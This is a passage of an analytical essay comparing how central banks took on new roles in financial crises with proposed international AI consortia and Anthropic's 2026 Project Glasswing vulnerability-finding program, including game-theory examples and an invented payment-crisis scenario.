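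Rajan thought central bankers deserved to be called heroes for repairing markets in the crisis, but he objected to the huge bond purchases that followed, which were meant to push down long-term interest rates. He offered several guesses, without choosing among them, about why such cautious people had become so inventive. They may have trusted their own economic training, become overconfident after saving the banks, found it politically impossible to stop at rescuing Wall Street, or simply felt a duty to help.

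In his 2018 book, Tucker answered that central banks "did not volunteer" for the role and that governments had put them in it. Mervyn King had already told Rajan, a few weeks before retiring as governor of the Bank of England, that he was "getting out of town" if central bankers were the only game in town.

The crisis years mostly support Tucker. In September 2008 Bernanke pressed the Treasury to take a rescue package to Congress, saying that the Fed lacked the resources and that democratic legitimacy required going to Congress. Mabbett and Schelkle call this "somewhat disingenuous", since the Fed could create the money, but a central banker who wanted a larger role would be unlikely to ask Congress to take over. They also report that the leaders of the four largest euro-area countries gave Draghi the go-ahead for OMT at the June 2012 summit, before he asked the ECB's Governing Council.

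Rajan's account fits some later purchases better. The Fed was still buying mortgage securities in late 2021, months after Congress approved $1.9 trillion of new spending, so it was not making up for a legislature that refused to act. The two men also disagree less than their exchange suggests. Tucker accepts that central bankers can find it "intoxicating" to be the only game in town, and that politicians who have left the recovery to the central bank may then ask it to steer credit toward good causes.

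Neither account explains why the ECB asked Italy to change its labor law. The Italian government had not given the ECB that task, and the ECB's duty to keep prices stable does not clearly include it.

### Ambition, the financial industry and elastic laws

Organizational ambition is a more natural explanation for the letter to Italy. In a letter that Tucker quotes, Milton Friedman wrote that central bankers cared above all about "avoiding accountability" and "achieving prestige". The economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini also modeled officials as seeking esteem, but concluded that this serves the public if officials can earn esteem only by achieving the goal that the legislature set. Tucker points out that this stops working as officials take on more tasks, because a central banker whom the public admires for fighting climate change may not mind much if inflation rises.

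Ambition was probably not the main reason central banks' role expanded, since legislatures gave them many of their new powers and they turned some work away. Davies, in *Are central banks too powerful for their own good?*, notes that after the crisis the Bank of England began supervising insurers for the first time, and the ECB became the direct supervisor of more than 80% of the EU's banking sector. Tucker told Chicago Booth Review's *The Reluctant Central Banker* (2018) that the Bank of England had argued against some of the powers it was offered. He was helping to design those powers at the time, so he has direct knowledge but is not neutral. There is some evidence of ambition, as the Fed wanted to keep its 2020 programs open after the Treasury wanted them closed.

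He also suspects that politicians may give a central bank more powers in order to weaken its independence, since officials with very broad powers feel bound to consult political leaders about using them.

Others suspect that central banks' role expanded because of the financial industry's influence. If so, central banks would help well-connected firms first and on easy terms. The ECB's defense of Irish banks' bondholders fits that prediction, as do the mild terms for Bear Stearns. Commercial banks also have representatives on the boards of the regional Reserve Banks. In 2010 Congress took away those representatives' vote on Reserve Bank presidents, partly because it feared that the Fed was too close to the banks. However, Lehman was as well connected as Bear Stearns and was not rescued, and AIG's shareholders had to give up most of their company.

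Mabbett and Schelkle describe how banks can influence a central bank without lobbying it, which economists call financial dominance. The central bank keeps supplying money because the banks' collapse would hurt everyone. The terms of the help are better evidence of capture than the list of firms that received it, because a captured central bank and a conscientious one would help many of the same firms. The terms were suspiciously good for Bear Stearns's creditors but not for AIG's owners.

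Another explanation is that the laws were loose enough to permit almost anything. The economists Willem Buiter and Anne Sibert observed in 2008 that the Federal Reserve Act neither authorized nor forbade the Fed to buy corporate bonds, mortgages or shares. If loose wording were the main cause, the central bank with the loosest law should have gone furthest on its own.

The Bank of England had the fewest written limits and was the most reluctant to rescue banks without its government's involvement. Mabbett and Schelkle attribute the loose law to how few political bodies can block a decision in Britain. A British government with a majority can correct the Bank at any time, so Parliament has little need for detailed rules. Congress and the euro-area governments expect to have trouble agreeing on corrections later, so they write more rules in advance. The same divisions then stop them from acting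 in a crisis, which leaves the central bank to stretch the rules.

The wording of Section 13(3) was also the same when the Fed helped Bear Stearns, let Lehman fail and rescued AIG. A flexible law helps explain how a central bank can expand its role, but doesn't explain why it does so in some cases and not others.

### Tucker's mechanism in numbers

Tucker compares the minister's decision to a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and can predict how the other will respond. The numbers below are invented, and show how much each side loses in money, votes or reputation. In this example, the central bank loses nothing if the government acts.

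| What happens | Cost to the government | Cost to the central bank |
|---|---|---|
| The government acts | 4 | 0 |
| The government waits and the bank acts | 1 | 3 |
| The government waits and the bank holds back | 10 | 10 |

We solve the game by starting with the second move. Once the government has waited, the bank loses 3 if it acts and 10 if it holds back, so it acts. The government can foresee this, and it would lose 4 by acting but only 1 by waiting, so it waits. The bank ends up with the job even if it never wanted it, because its mandate makes the loss from holding back so large.

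The two costs add up to 4 whether the government or the central bank acts, so by waiting, the government only moves 3 of the 4 to the central bank. Tucker's main complaint is that the public gets a worse policy if bond purchases do a job better suited to taxes and spending, a cost that the table leaves out.

Suppose now that the bank has no suitable tool. Waiting would then cost the government 10, so it acts.

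The government also acts if the bank can credibly refuse to. Announcing a refusal is not enough, because once the government has waited, the bank still prefers a loss of 3 from acting to a loss of 10 from holding back. The refusal is credible only if the bank's loss from acting rises above 10, for example through severe legal penalties, or its loss from holding back falls below 3. The economist John Cochrane, commenting on Tucker's ideas, doubts that officials will keep to their "fine words" from good times in an emergency unless they lack the power to break them.

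The refusal does not have to be certain. Let q be the chance, in the government's view, that the bank will hold back. The average cost of waiting is then:

1(1 − q) + 10q = 1 + 9q

This is more than 4 when q is above one third, so the government acts if it thinks the chance of refusal is above one in three. If it would lose 28 from a crash instead of 10, it should act when that chance is above one in nine. But a worse crash would usually hurt the bank more too, which makes it harder to believe the bank would refuse.

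Finally, suppose the government cannot act. The bank acts instead, and the outcome looks the same as in the original game, with a passive government and a busy central bank. But the two situations call for opposite reforms. Taking away the bank's tool forces a reluctant government to act, with a loss of 4, but if the government is powerless, it causes the crash and each side loses 10. Bear Stearns was close to the powerless case and TALF to the reluctant one, so a ban on both kinds of lending would have had very different results in the two cases.

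### When central banks refused

In the basic game a central bank with a suitable tool never refuses, but real central banks sometimes have.

Lehman's failure is the hardest case for the model, because the Fed and the government both held back and both suffered. If Bernanke was right that the law prevented a loan, the Fed had no tool, and the government should have stepped in. But the Treasury had no money for a rescue and Congress had no time to provide it, so nobody could act. If Ball was right that the Fed could have lent, officials must have expected a failure to do much less damage than it did. A Fed that expected a loss of 2 from holding back and 3 from acting would have held back.

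Mabbett and Schelkle add that Paulson had publicly ruled out using taxpayers' money, which made it harder for the Fed to risk losses that might fall on taxpayers. All of this may have played a part. The law had not changed when the Fed lent to AIG two days after the weekend talks over Lehman, which suggests that officials had changed their minds about how much damage a failure would do.

The Bank of England's refusal in 2007 fits the model better. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had funded its rapid growth with short-term borrowing, and in August 2007 its lenders stopped renewing the loans. King opposed easier lending to banks because he thought it would encourage them to take more risks. The Bank could have asked the finance minister that month to approve a special loan for Northern Rock, but did not. Depositors later queued in the street to withdraw their money.

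The Bank had to lend more freely as the crisis spread, but it left much of the rescue to the government, which put more capital into its banks than any other EU government. Two larger banks, HBOS and Royal Bank of Scotland, received secret emergency loans only after the government had arranged to recapitalize them. Ministers could legally have ordered the Bank to lend sooner, but they feared how markets would react. The Bank was able to refuse because the government could act quickly, although the delay did damage at Northern Rock.

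The Fed's reluctance to lend to US states and cities before 2020 has a similar explanation. It already had the power to buy their short-term debt, but Congress could send them money instead, and had done so in its 2009 stimulus law. A few states with budget trouble also threatened the Fed's goals less than a frozen national credit market did, so refusing to lend did those goals little harm. In 2020 the pandemic hit every state at once, which made refusing more harmful, and Congress provided money to cover the first losses on the loans, which made lending less risky for the Fed.

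This account is plausible, but anyone who already knows what a central bank decided can choose costs for the model that make the decision look inevitable. The model is therefore more useful for showing which facts matter than for proving why a particular official acted.

Mabbett and Schelkle prefer a different game, chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Neither has to move first, and each may exaggerate how little room it has to turn. In their account, the ECB played this game with some success. In the spring of 2010 it refused to help further with the debt crisis until governments created an emergency fund, and it began buying bonds once they agreed. Buiter had argued that governments usually win such contests because they have final authority. Mabbett and Schelkle think that in a financial crisis governments win by failing to decide,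 which leaves the central bank to prevent the crash.

Tucker objects to this strategy on principle. He argues that a central bank that holds back to make governments act is setting aside the duty elected legislators gave it. His objection is convincing when the law clearly allows the bank to help, but less so when the bank's powers are in doubt, as the ECB's were, because a bank that insists on a legal limit is also respecting the legislature. Tucker himself thinks that in 2012 the ECB should have asked the EU's Council of Ministers whether it wanted the euro rescued, instead of assuming that it did.

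### Whether central bank support delayed governments

Many people assume that central bank support made governments put off hard decisions. The German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the German government, warned that cheap borrowing can tempt governments to postpone budget cuts and structural reforms. Davies wrote in 2016 that governments were "doing little" while the ECB preserved the euro.

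The figures behind this claim are weak. DW's *ECB caught in vicious cycle* reports that crisis countries carried out more than half of the reforms that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recommended when their interest rates were high, but less than 20% some time after Draghi's promise. *What Causes the Delay in Reforms in Europe?* (Rieth and Gehrt, 2016) lists the end of the recession and the financial assistance to crisis countries as other possible causes of the slowdown, and concludes that the academic literature gives no clear answer.

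Draghi took the opposite view. According to Novinite, he said that ECB research had found "no convincing evidence" that high interest rates lead to more reforms, and he added that low rates probably help. He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but a later study outside the ECB supports it.

Gnath, Kastrop and colleagues, in *The Impact of Monetary Policy on Structural Reforms in the Euro Area*, tested both views on most euro-area countries from 2006 to 2016. Because a recession affects both interest rates and reforms, they used the movement in market interest rates on the days of ECB announcements, which isolates the part of each decision that investors had not expected. They measured reform by the share of the OECD's recommendations that each country acted on, which averaged about 33%.

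An unexpected cut of a quarter of a percentage point raised this share by about 20 percentage points over two years. The effect was strongest in countries with the weakest economies and public finances, and the study found no significant effect in the euro area's core. Gnath and colleagues think that looser monetary policy helped governments compensate the losers from reform and made the short-term pain easier to bear.

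An effect that large deserves some caution, partly because the OECD measure counts minor and major reforms equally and ignores later reversals. The study also covers ordinary reforms such as changes to job protection, which a country can make while still leaving the next bank rescue to the ECB. But the study is better evidence than DW's comparison, and it counts against the simple claim that cheap money stops reform.

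The evidence from government budgets is mixed. *Monetary-Fiscal Crosswinds in the European Monetary Union* examines the four largest euro-area economies from 1991 to 2019. When the ECB cut its short-term rate, governments ran larger deficits, which reinforced the stimulus. But the paper finds that the budget balance before interest "barely moves" when the ECB pushes down long-term rates instead. This second finding fits Tucker's picture of governments leaving the work to the central bank.

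However, Hachula, Piffer and Rieth (2020) found that government spending before interest rose after the ECB's unconventional measures. Both findings can be true, because if a government spends €5 billion more and a stronger economy brings in €5 billion more tax, its balance does not change. The government has responded to the ECB's support without borrowing more to add to the stimulus.

Bank rescues suggest that the cause can also run the other way, with a shortage of public money leading to heavier use of the central bank. *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (Acharya, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) uses data on the aid that euro-area governments gave their banks between 2007 and 2009. Governments with weak finances were less likely to provide new capital. Their weakened banks then bought risky government bonds and kept lending to failing companies, as the researchers explain on VoxEU, and came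 to depend more on loans from the ECB. But the ECB was already lending freely to banks in those years, which may have made it easier for governments to delay providing capital.

The delay that matters most to Tucker's argument is a government's failure to build something that could replace the central bank in the next crisis, and no study here measures it. Euro-area governments did create a permanent rescue fund while the ECB was supporting them, and in mid-2012 they agreed to build a banking union with common supervision. Mabbett and Schelkle credit much of this to the ECB's bargaining, since it repeatedly tried to withdraw its support and offered to buy bonds if governments acted. If they are right, central bank support does not necessarily stop governments from acting, provided they cannot be sure it will continue.

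## Proposed AI consortia and the Project Glasswing example

As of early December 2026, a few competing American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hold the world's most capable AI systems, and no consortium does. Researchers have drawn up plans for one. Its founders would have to decide how it should respond to requests for help outside its task, a question the founders of central banks left partly open. The closest existing parallel is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws.

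### Four plans for building advanced AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest plan, in which MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with all the mental abilities of a human being. MAGIC's member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, though companies could still build narrow systems for particular jobs. A related paper, *Taking control* (2023), adds a global cap on computing power, closed facilities and an isolated network. The member states would support MAGIC jointly, and new development would begin only after world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe and beneficial.

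MAGIC's main purpose would be research on keeping powerful AI under control, but its members would also share the benefits "equitably". Suppose hackers attack a member's power grid, and the government asks MAGIC to find the weakness with its best system. This is not research on controlling AI, but the government could describe the help as its share of the benefits. Nobody else could offer the same help, because the members would have banned all comparable systems. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether states would ever agree to such a ban.

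A joint laboratory modeled on CERN, the European particle physics center, would be looser. CERN's member states pay for machines that few could afford alone, and each has one vote on the governing council. Other countries remain free to build rival machines. CERN's founding convention of 1953 is unusually clear about outside requests. It confines the laboratory to basic research, states that it shall have "no concern with work for military requirements", and requires it to make its results generally available.

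An AI laboratory could not copy these rules unchanged. If it published a system that finds flaws in software, attackers could use the system as easily as defenders. The ban on military work would also be hard to apply, because a hospital and an army may run the same software, and finding a flaw in it helps both.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes CERN and the Manhattan Project as the usual models for an international AI project. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks neither fits well because people would probably use AGI mainly for commerce. It prefers Intelsat, which a group of governments founded in 1964 to build and own a global satellite communications network.

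Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project with two main aims, which are to have a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found the project and ban the training of comparable systems outside it. The United States would run it day to day, and the other members would have real influence over only a few decisions. Votes would depend on ownership shares, and the United States would have 52% of them. That would be enough to win any simple majority vote, but for a two-thirds vote the United States would also need the support of partners holding nearly 15%.

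Intelsat's agreement, in force from 1973, allowed it to provide specialized services on request, outside its main business of public telecommunications, as long as they were not for military purposes and the public service did not suffer. An AI consortium could usefully copy the second condition, which makes clear whose needs come first. In Forethought's version, American officials would probably decide most such requests, since running the project day to day includes deciding what its computers work on.

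The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that one or more corporations, rather than a new international body, build AGI under rules set by a government, probably the American one. People and governments around the world could buy shares in these corporations, which would have stronger internal governance than usual. The model does not require a ban on rivals. According to the summary in *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, Bostrom favors it partly because property rights are well tested in practice, unlike a newly designed institution.

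American corporate charters usually allow any lawful business, so few requests would fall outside such a company's purpose. A government in trouble would be a customer like any other. The company's board or the government that wrote the safety rules could refuse to serve it without needing to consult a mandate.

MAGIC and Forethought's project would each have a unique tool by design, because their members would ban everyone else's, much as the law lets only a central bank create reserves. A laboratory like CERN would have a unique tool only if nobody else could afford the same computers, and one of Bostrom's companies only if it got far ahead of the others.

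### Bodies that would test AI without owning it

Other proposals would give a new body power over AI systems but no systems of its own. The best known is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. It calls for an American standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization, funded by the brokerage industry, that polices brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

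At first, companies would volunteer their most capable models for testing, up to 30 days before release. The body would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The industry would provide most of the money, but independent members would hold a majority on the board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a government agency instead, like the one that regulates American aviation, with the power to block unsafe models.

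Either body would have authority but no unique tool. If attackers began using a flaw in hospital software, the standards body could keep a dangerous model off the market, but it would not have its own model to find or repair the flaw. The hospitals would have to ask the companies for help.

Two features of Hassabis's plan make this less clear-cut. First, the body would have every leading company's newest model before the public did. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that this would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Using those models for something other than testing would also be tempting in an emergency, so the charter would need to specify whether this is allowed. Second, the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the danger became serious enough. This would be a power to stop work, but perhaps no other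 organization could use it as quickly.

The body might also turn out weaker than planned. Nguyen and colleagues note that outside testers now get access to models only when a company agrees, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. They compare industry funding to the pre-2008 practice of banks paying the agencies that rated their securities. They propose writing funding and access into the same multiyear agreement, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either one.

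The idea spread quickly but has not yet produced a regulator. In April, a contributor to the legal website Lawfare proposed a regulator like FINRA, and Google adopted the structure in June. Days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who had accused the Fed of overreach, helped develop it. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the administration circulated a draft executive order but the effort stalled. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) reports that the White House announced a safety pact on September 29 that leaves the companies to police themselves.

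### Who got Project Glasswing's model

In April 2026, Anthropic had something close to a unique tool. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), every major operating system and web browser had some. One flaw, in a system known for its security, was 27 years old. Attackers could have used the model to find the same flaws, so Anthropic did not release it to the public but gave it to organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws first. The table shows how access changed.

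| Date in 2026 | Who gained or lost access | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | 11 partners and more than 40 other organizations gained Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| June 2 | About 150 more organizations became eligible | Anthropic, after consulting the US government |
| June 12 | All customers lost two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | US government |
| Late June | About 100 US organizations regained Mythos 5 | US government |
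| July 1 | Fable 5 returned worldwide | US government |
| October 6 | Security teams could apply for one of three levels of access | Anthropic |

Anthropic chose the first recipients itself. The partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

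For the second group, Anthropic looked for organizations whose software was so widely used that an attack on it could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The group covered more than 15 countries and added power, water and healthcare organizations, which the first group mostly lacked. The criteria are sensible, but nobody outside the company had voted on them.

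Banks outside the United States were the most clearly disadvantaged in the first round. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank Anthropic named, but a source cited in Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026) said Bank of America had also taken part from the start. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Bank of New York Mellon soon gained access. That report appeared on April 26, but a source told S&P Global that banks in the euro area were still waiting on May 8. These banks had to rely on others to find flaws in the software they used, while some American competitors could search for flaws themselves.

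### What governments and central banks asked for

Central bankers, who had decided in 2008 which countries got dollars, were now among those asking a company for help. *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the model dominated the meetings of finance ministers and central bankers in Washington that April. Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the large economies. According to Retail Banker International, he asked Anthropic to brief the board's members on the weaknesses the model had found in the financial system, and the company agreed.

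Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's Bundesbank, went further and said that all institutions should have access, partly to keep competition fair. PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing* describes how European officials also pressed their American counterparts to share information. These requests conflicted with Anthropic's reason for limiting access, because each additional user made a leak or misuse more likely. Nagel's concern about fairness was still reasonable, since the company's choices favored American banks, even if unintentionally.

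The ECB could not decide who received the model, so it used its authority over banks. Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) reports that it planned to question them about the model's risks during its regular supervisory talks. Pape's *ECB tells banks* (2026) reports that in July the ECB ordered them, including the European units of JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, to fix gaps in their defenses by October 31.

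In mid-April the American government was seeking wider access to Mythos for itself, and Amodei went to the White House to discuss this, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). The White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organizations, citing security and a shortage of computing power, The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint". On June 2, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others, Anthropic announced an expansion about twice that size. The White House's objection may have delayed it.

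Ten days later the government used a legal power instead. It ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version for the general public with safeguards against misuse. The order did not explain the security concern in detail, but Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that complying meant shutting off both models for everyone, including Americans. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

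The Commerce Department first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick approved this after the company worked with the government on the risks. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the approval covered about 100 organizations. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that it had also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

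For those two and a half weeks, elected officials and their appointees controlled access, and they acted much faster than Congress did in 2008. But the order only let the government withdraw the tool, so a hospital or water company that lost Mythos 5 on June 12 did not get a government model in its place. The officials also had no established procedure, so they and the company negotiated the terms as they went.

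### Flaws found and flaws fixed

A flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) states that by November Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings, but only 217 of them were marked as fixed in its public ledger. The count comes from Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck.

The ledger lists 7,349 of the findings. Removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic withdrew leaves 5,276. Anthropic had not yet reported 193 of these to the software's maintainers. It had reported another 4,866 that were not marked as fixed, and the remaining 217 were fixed. The fixed flaws made up about 4% of the valid entries and 0.6% of all findings. Only 15 of the fixes came after early September.

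Garrity concluded that Glasswing was overwhelming the people it was supposed to help. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had checked, 19 did not describe real vulnerabilities, and he confirmed six as low in severity.

The figure of 217 leaves out much of what Project Glasswing did. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the ledger covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic reports itself. If Microsoft or Cisco finds and repairs a flaw in its own products, the repair does not appear there. The initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and outsiders cannot tell how many they have repaired. The figure is therefore good evidence that repairs to open-source software are falling far behind discoveries, but not that the program failed.

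The main shortage was of people. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October but had checked only about 6,000 by hand. It had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for all reports, and launched a service that lets others request a scan and sort through the results themselves. This may speed up the work, but it also passes much of the checking to maintainers.

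### How long the advantage lasted

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Public models could already do some of the same work. When Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, it found that other public models could identify the same flaws without a bypass. It counted OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models with that level of ability.

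Those flaws were minor and already known, so this does not prove that other companies had caught up with Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws before its launch. Anthropic was also arguing against the government's order, so it had reason to stress what other models could do. In November Anthropic still appeared to be ahead. In the comparison published with Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its newest model scored 76% on a cybersecurity test and OpenAI's specialized model scored 61%, although the two scores are based on different tasks. Organizations without access to Mythos could use public models to look for some flaws, so Anthropic's advantage was only partial, and the company expected it to be brief.

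### A company's program and a consortium

Project Glasswing involved many organizations, but it was not a consortium, because Anthropic owned the model and set the terms. The partners could use the model and shared what they learned, but they had no vote, and a bank or government that Anthropic left out had no formal way to appeal. In a consortium of states, a minister could at least make the case for the country's banks to a governing council.

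Anthropic also had a commercial interest in which participants it chose, because they would pay for the model once their free credits ran out. It could worry less about this than a consortium could, since people expect a company to sell things. A public body would have had to explain why it admitted JPMorgan Chase before any European bank.

A company can also change the purpose of such a program much more easily than a group of states can. Glasswing began as an effort to secure important software. By November Anthropic was also offering its latest Mythos model to vetted life scientists through a separate program. This may well be a good use of the model, and Anthropic needed nobody's permission for it. States that wanted to do the same with a consortium's system might have to amend a treaty.

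The June order cut off users in every country because Anthropic is an American company, and a consortium with its computers in the United States could receive the same order. The consortium's founding treaty would have to protect members' access from the host government, much as the European treaties protect the ECB from instructions by any member state.

Anthropic recognized in April that a company might not be the best long-term home for this work. It suggested "an independent, third-party body" that would bring together private and public organizations. In October it moved Glasswing's members into an access program that it runs itself.

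## Whether an AI consortium would face the same pressure

Suppose several states took up Anthropic's suggestion of an independent body and gave it a model that nobody else could match. The central bank cases suggest five conditions that would push such a consortium beyond its charter: it has a unique tool, its charter obliges it to act, the charter's wording can be stretched, voters do not see the costs, and elected bodies are unable, unwilling or too slow to act themselves. No such consortium exists, so any claim about how one would behave is an inference, but the published plans and the events of 2026 offer some evidence on each condition.

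### The five conditions

A consortium whose members had banned rival systems would nominally have a unique tool, but whether it had one in practice would depend on what a country in trouble lacked. A bank can use new central bank money as soon as it reaches the bank's account, whereas engineers must test and install a software repair before it is useful. In Project Glasswing, fixes to open-source software fell far behind the discovery of flaws because too few people were available to make them. A country short of engineers would therefore gain less from the consortium's model than a bank short of cash gains from a loan.

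None of the four plans for building advanced AI clearly makes a consortium responsible for emergency repairs, though MAGIC's promise to share benefits "equitably" comes close. By contrast, Brookings notes that elected representatives in the United States have delegated to the central bank the authority to lend to banks as a last resort. But a legal duty may matter less than it seems. Section 13(3) allowed but did not require the Fed to lend to AIG, and the Fed did so because it feared the damage a refusal would do. A consortium's officials would have the same fear if hospitals could not pay their suppliers. Members that had given up their own systems would also have a fair claim to help.

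Elastic wording would be hard to avoid. A duty to "develop AI safely" might cover only laboratory experiments, or also protecting the public from bad software. The Cato Institute points out that a legislature can rescind or recast a central bank's mandate, so it can correct such a problem. Changing a consortium's treaty would probably require every member's agreement, as changing the ECB's does. Mabbett and Schelkle's account of central banks suggests that founders in this position write detailed rules. Such rules would be harder to write for AI, because nobody can list in advance what the systems will be able to do.

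Members would already have paid for the computers, so an emergency would produce no new bill for a parliament to approve. It would take computer time away from research, but voters would see little of that loss. Secrecy could hide more from them. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the US administration did not plan to publish its new framework for reviewing advanced models. The public does not know which models it covers or which "trusted partners" get early access. Still, people would notice if their bank cards stopped working, and a country would know if it was at the back of the queue.

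As for elected bodies, the US government in 2026 moved faster to stop an AI system than to use one. The order to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, and the company announced the same day that it was shutting both models down. Two days earlier, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that technology leaders at federal agencies still lacked clear direction on how to get and use Mythos, two months after Anthropic launched the first version.

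Congress was slower, and in September it had "so far done little" to restrain the industry, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Sanders's bill would have created a Department of Artificial Intelligence and paused the most advanced AI development until the department had written safety rules. It was unlikely to pass because lawmakers could not agree even on weaker measures. Congress had the legal power to act, so its inaction was mostly due to unwillingness.

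The government has a partial fallback. WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026) reports that in June President Trump ordered agencies to coordinate the search for software flaws through a clearinghouse led by the Treasury. The clearinghouse can direct the work but depends on someone else to supply the model. On this evidence, a government could take over decisions about a consortium's system within hours or weeks, but it could not replace the system.

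### An invented payment crisis

This scenario and its numbers are fictional. Twelve states belong to a consortium chartered "to develop advanced AI safely and to share its benefits among the members". A faulty update to widely used banking software stops card payments and wage transfers in nine of them. Their central banks can create all the money anyone needs, but while the software is down they can deliver it only as banknotes. Each country's engineers expect repairs to take three weeks. The consortium's model could repair one country's systems in three days, using a fifth of the consortium's computers.

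The nine governments ask for help. The charter doesn't mention repairs, but the consortium's lawyers decide that a repair counts as sharing benefits. The director keeps two-fifths of the computers for monitoring the consortium's own most capable models, which would be dangerous to leave unwatched, and assigns the rest to repairs. That is enough for three countries at a time, so the last three will wait until the ninth day. Pausing the monitoring would let the consortium repair five countries at a time and finish on the sixth day. If running all the computers costs $10 million a day, the nine repairs use $54 million of computing that no parliament has voted to spend on them.

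The consortium must now rank the countries. One has 60 million people and is losing $1.2 billion a day, or $20 per person. Another has 5 million people and is losing $300 million a day, or $60 per person. The larger country comes first by total losses, but the smaller one comes first by losses per person. A country that pays a large share of the consortium's budget might expect to come before both. Engineers can supply these figures, but they have no special knowledge of which one should determine the ranking.

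Before starting work, the consortium sets three conditions. Each recipient must make its banks install security updates within 14 days, let the consortium inspect the repaired software for a year, and order its intelligence agencies to disclose the software flaws they keep secret for spying. The first two conditions protect the repair, much as the guarantee in Trichet's letter protected the loans to Irish banks. The third might make everyone safer, but the payment systems would work without it, so it resembles the ECB's request that Italy change its labor law.

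| Step in the scenario | Closest central bank case | Could elected governments have taken over? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that the charter allows repairs | The Fed's reading of Section 13(3) in 2008 | Yes, ministers could vote on the request within a day |
| Repairing the software | The Fed's loan to AIG | No, their own engineers need three weeks |
| Ranking the countries | The Fed's choice of swap line recipients in 2008 | Yes, by a vote or by a rule agreed in advance |
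| Setting the conditions | The ECB's letters to Ireland and Italy | Yes, national parliaments can change security laws |
| Inspecting the software for a year | The Fed's swap lines, five of which became permanent | Yes, ministers could set an earlier end date |

Only the repair required the consortium's unique tool. Elected governments had the power and time to make every other decision, though they might not have wanted to. Nine of the twelve ministers would be voting on their own country's place in the queue, and each might prefer to let the director choose and take the blame. Ministers could agree on a rule much more easily before the crisis, because none of them would yet know which countries it would favor.

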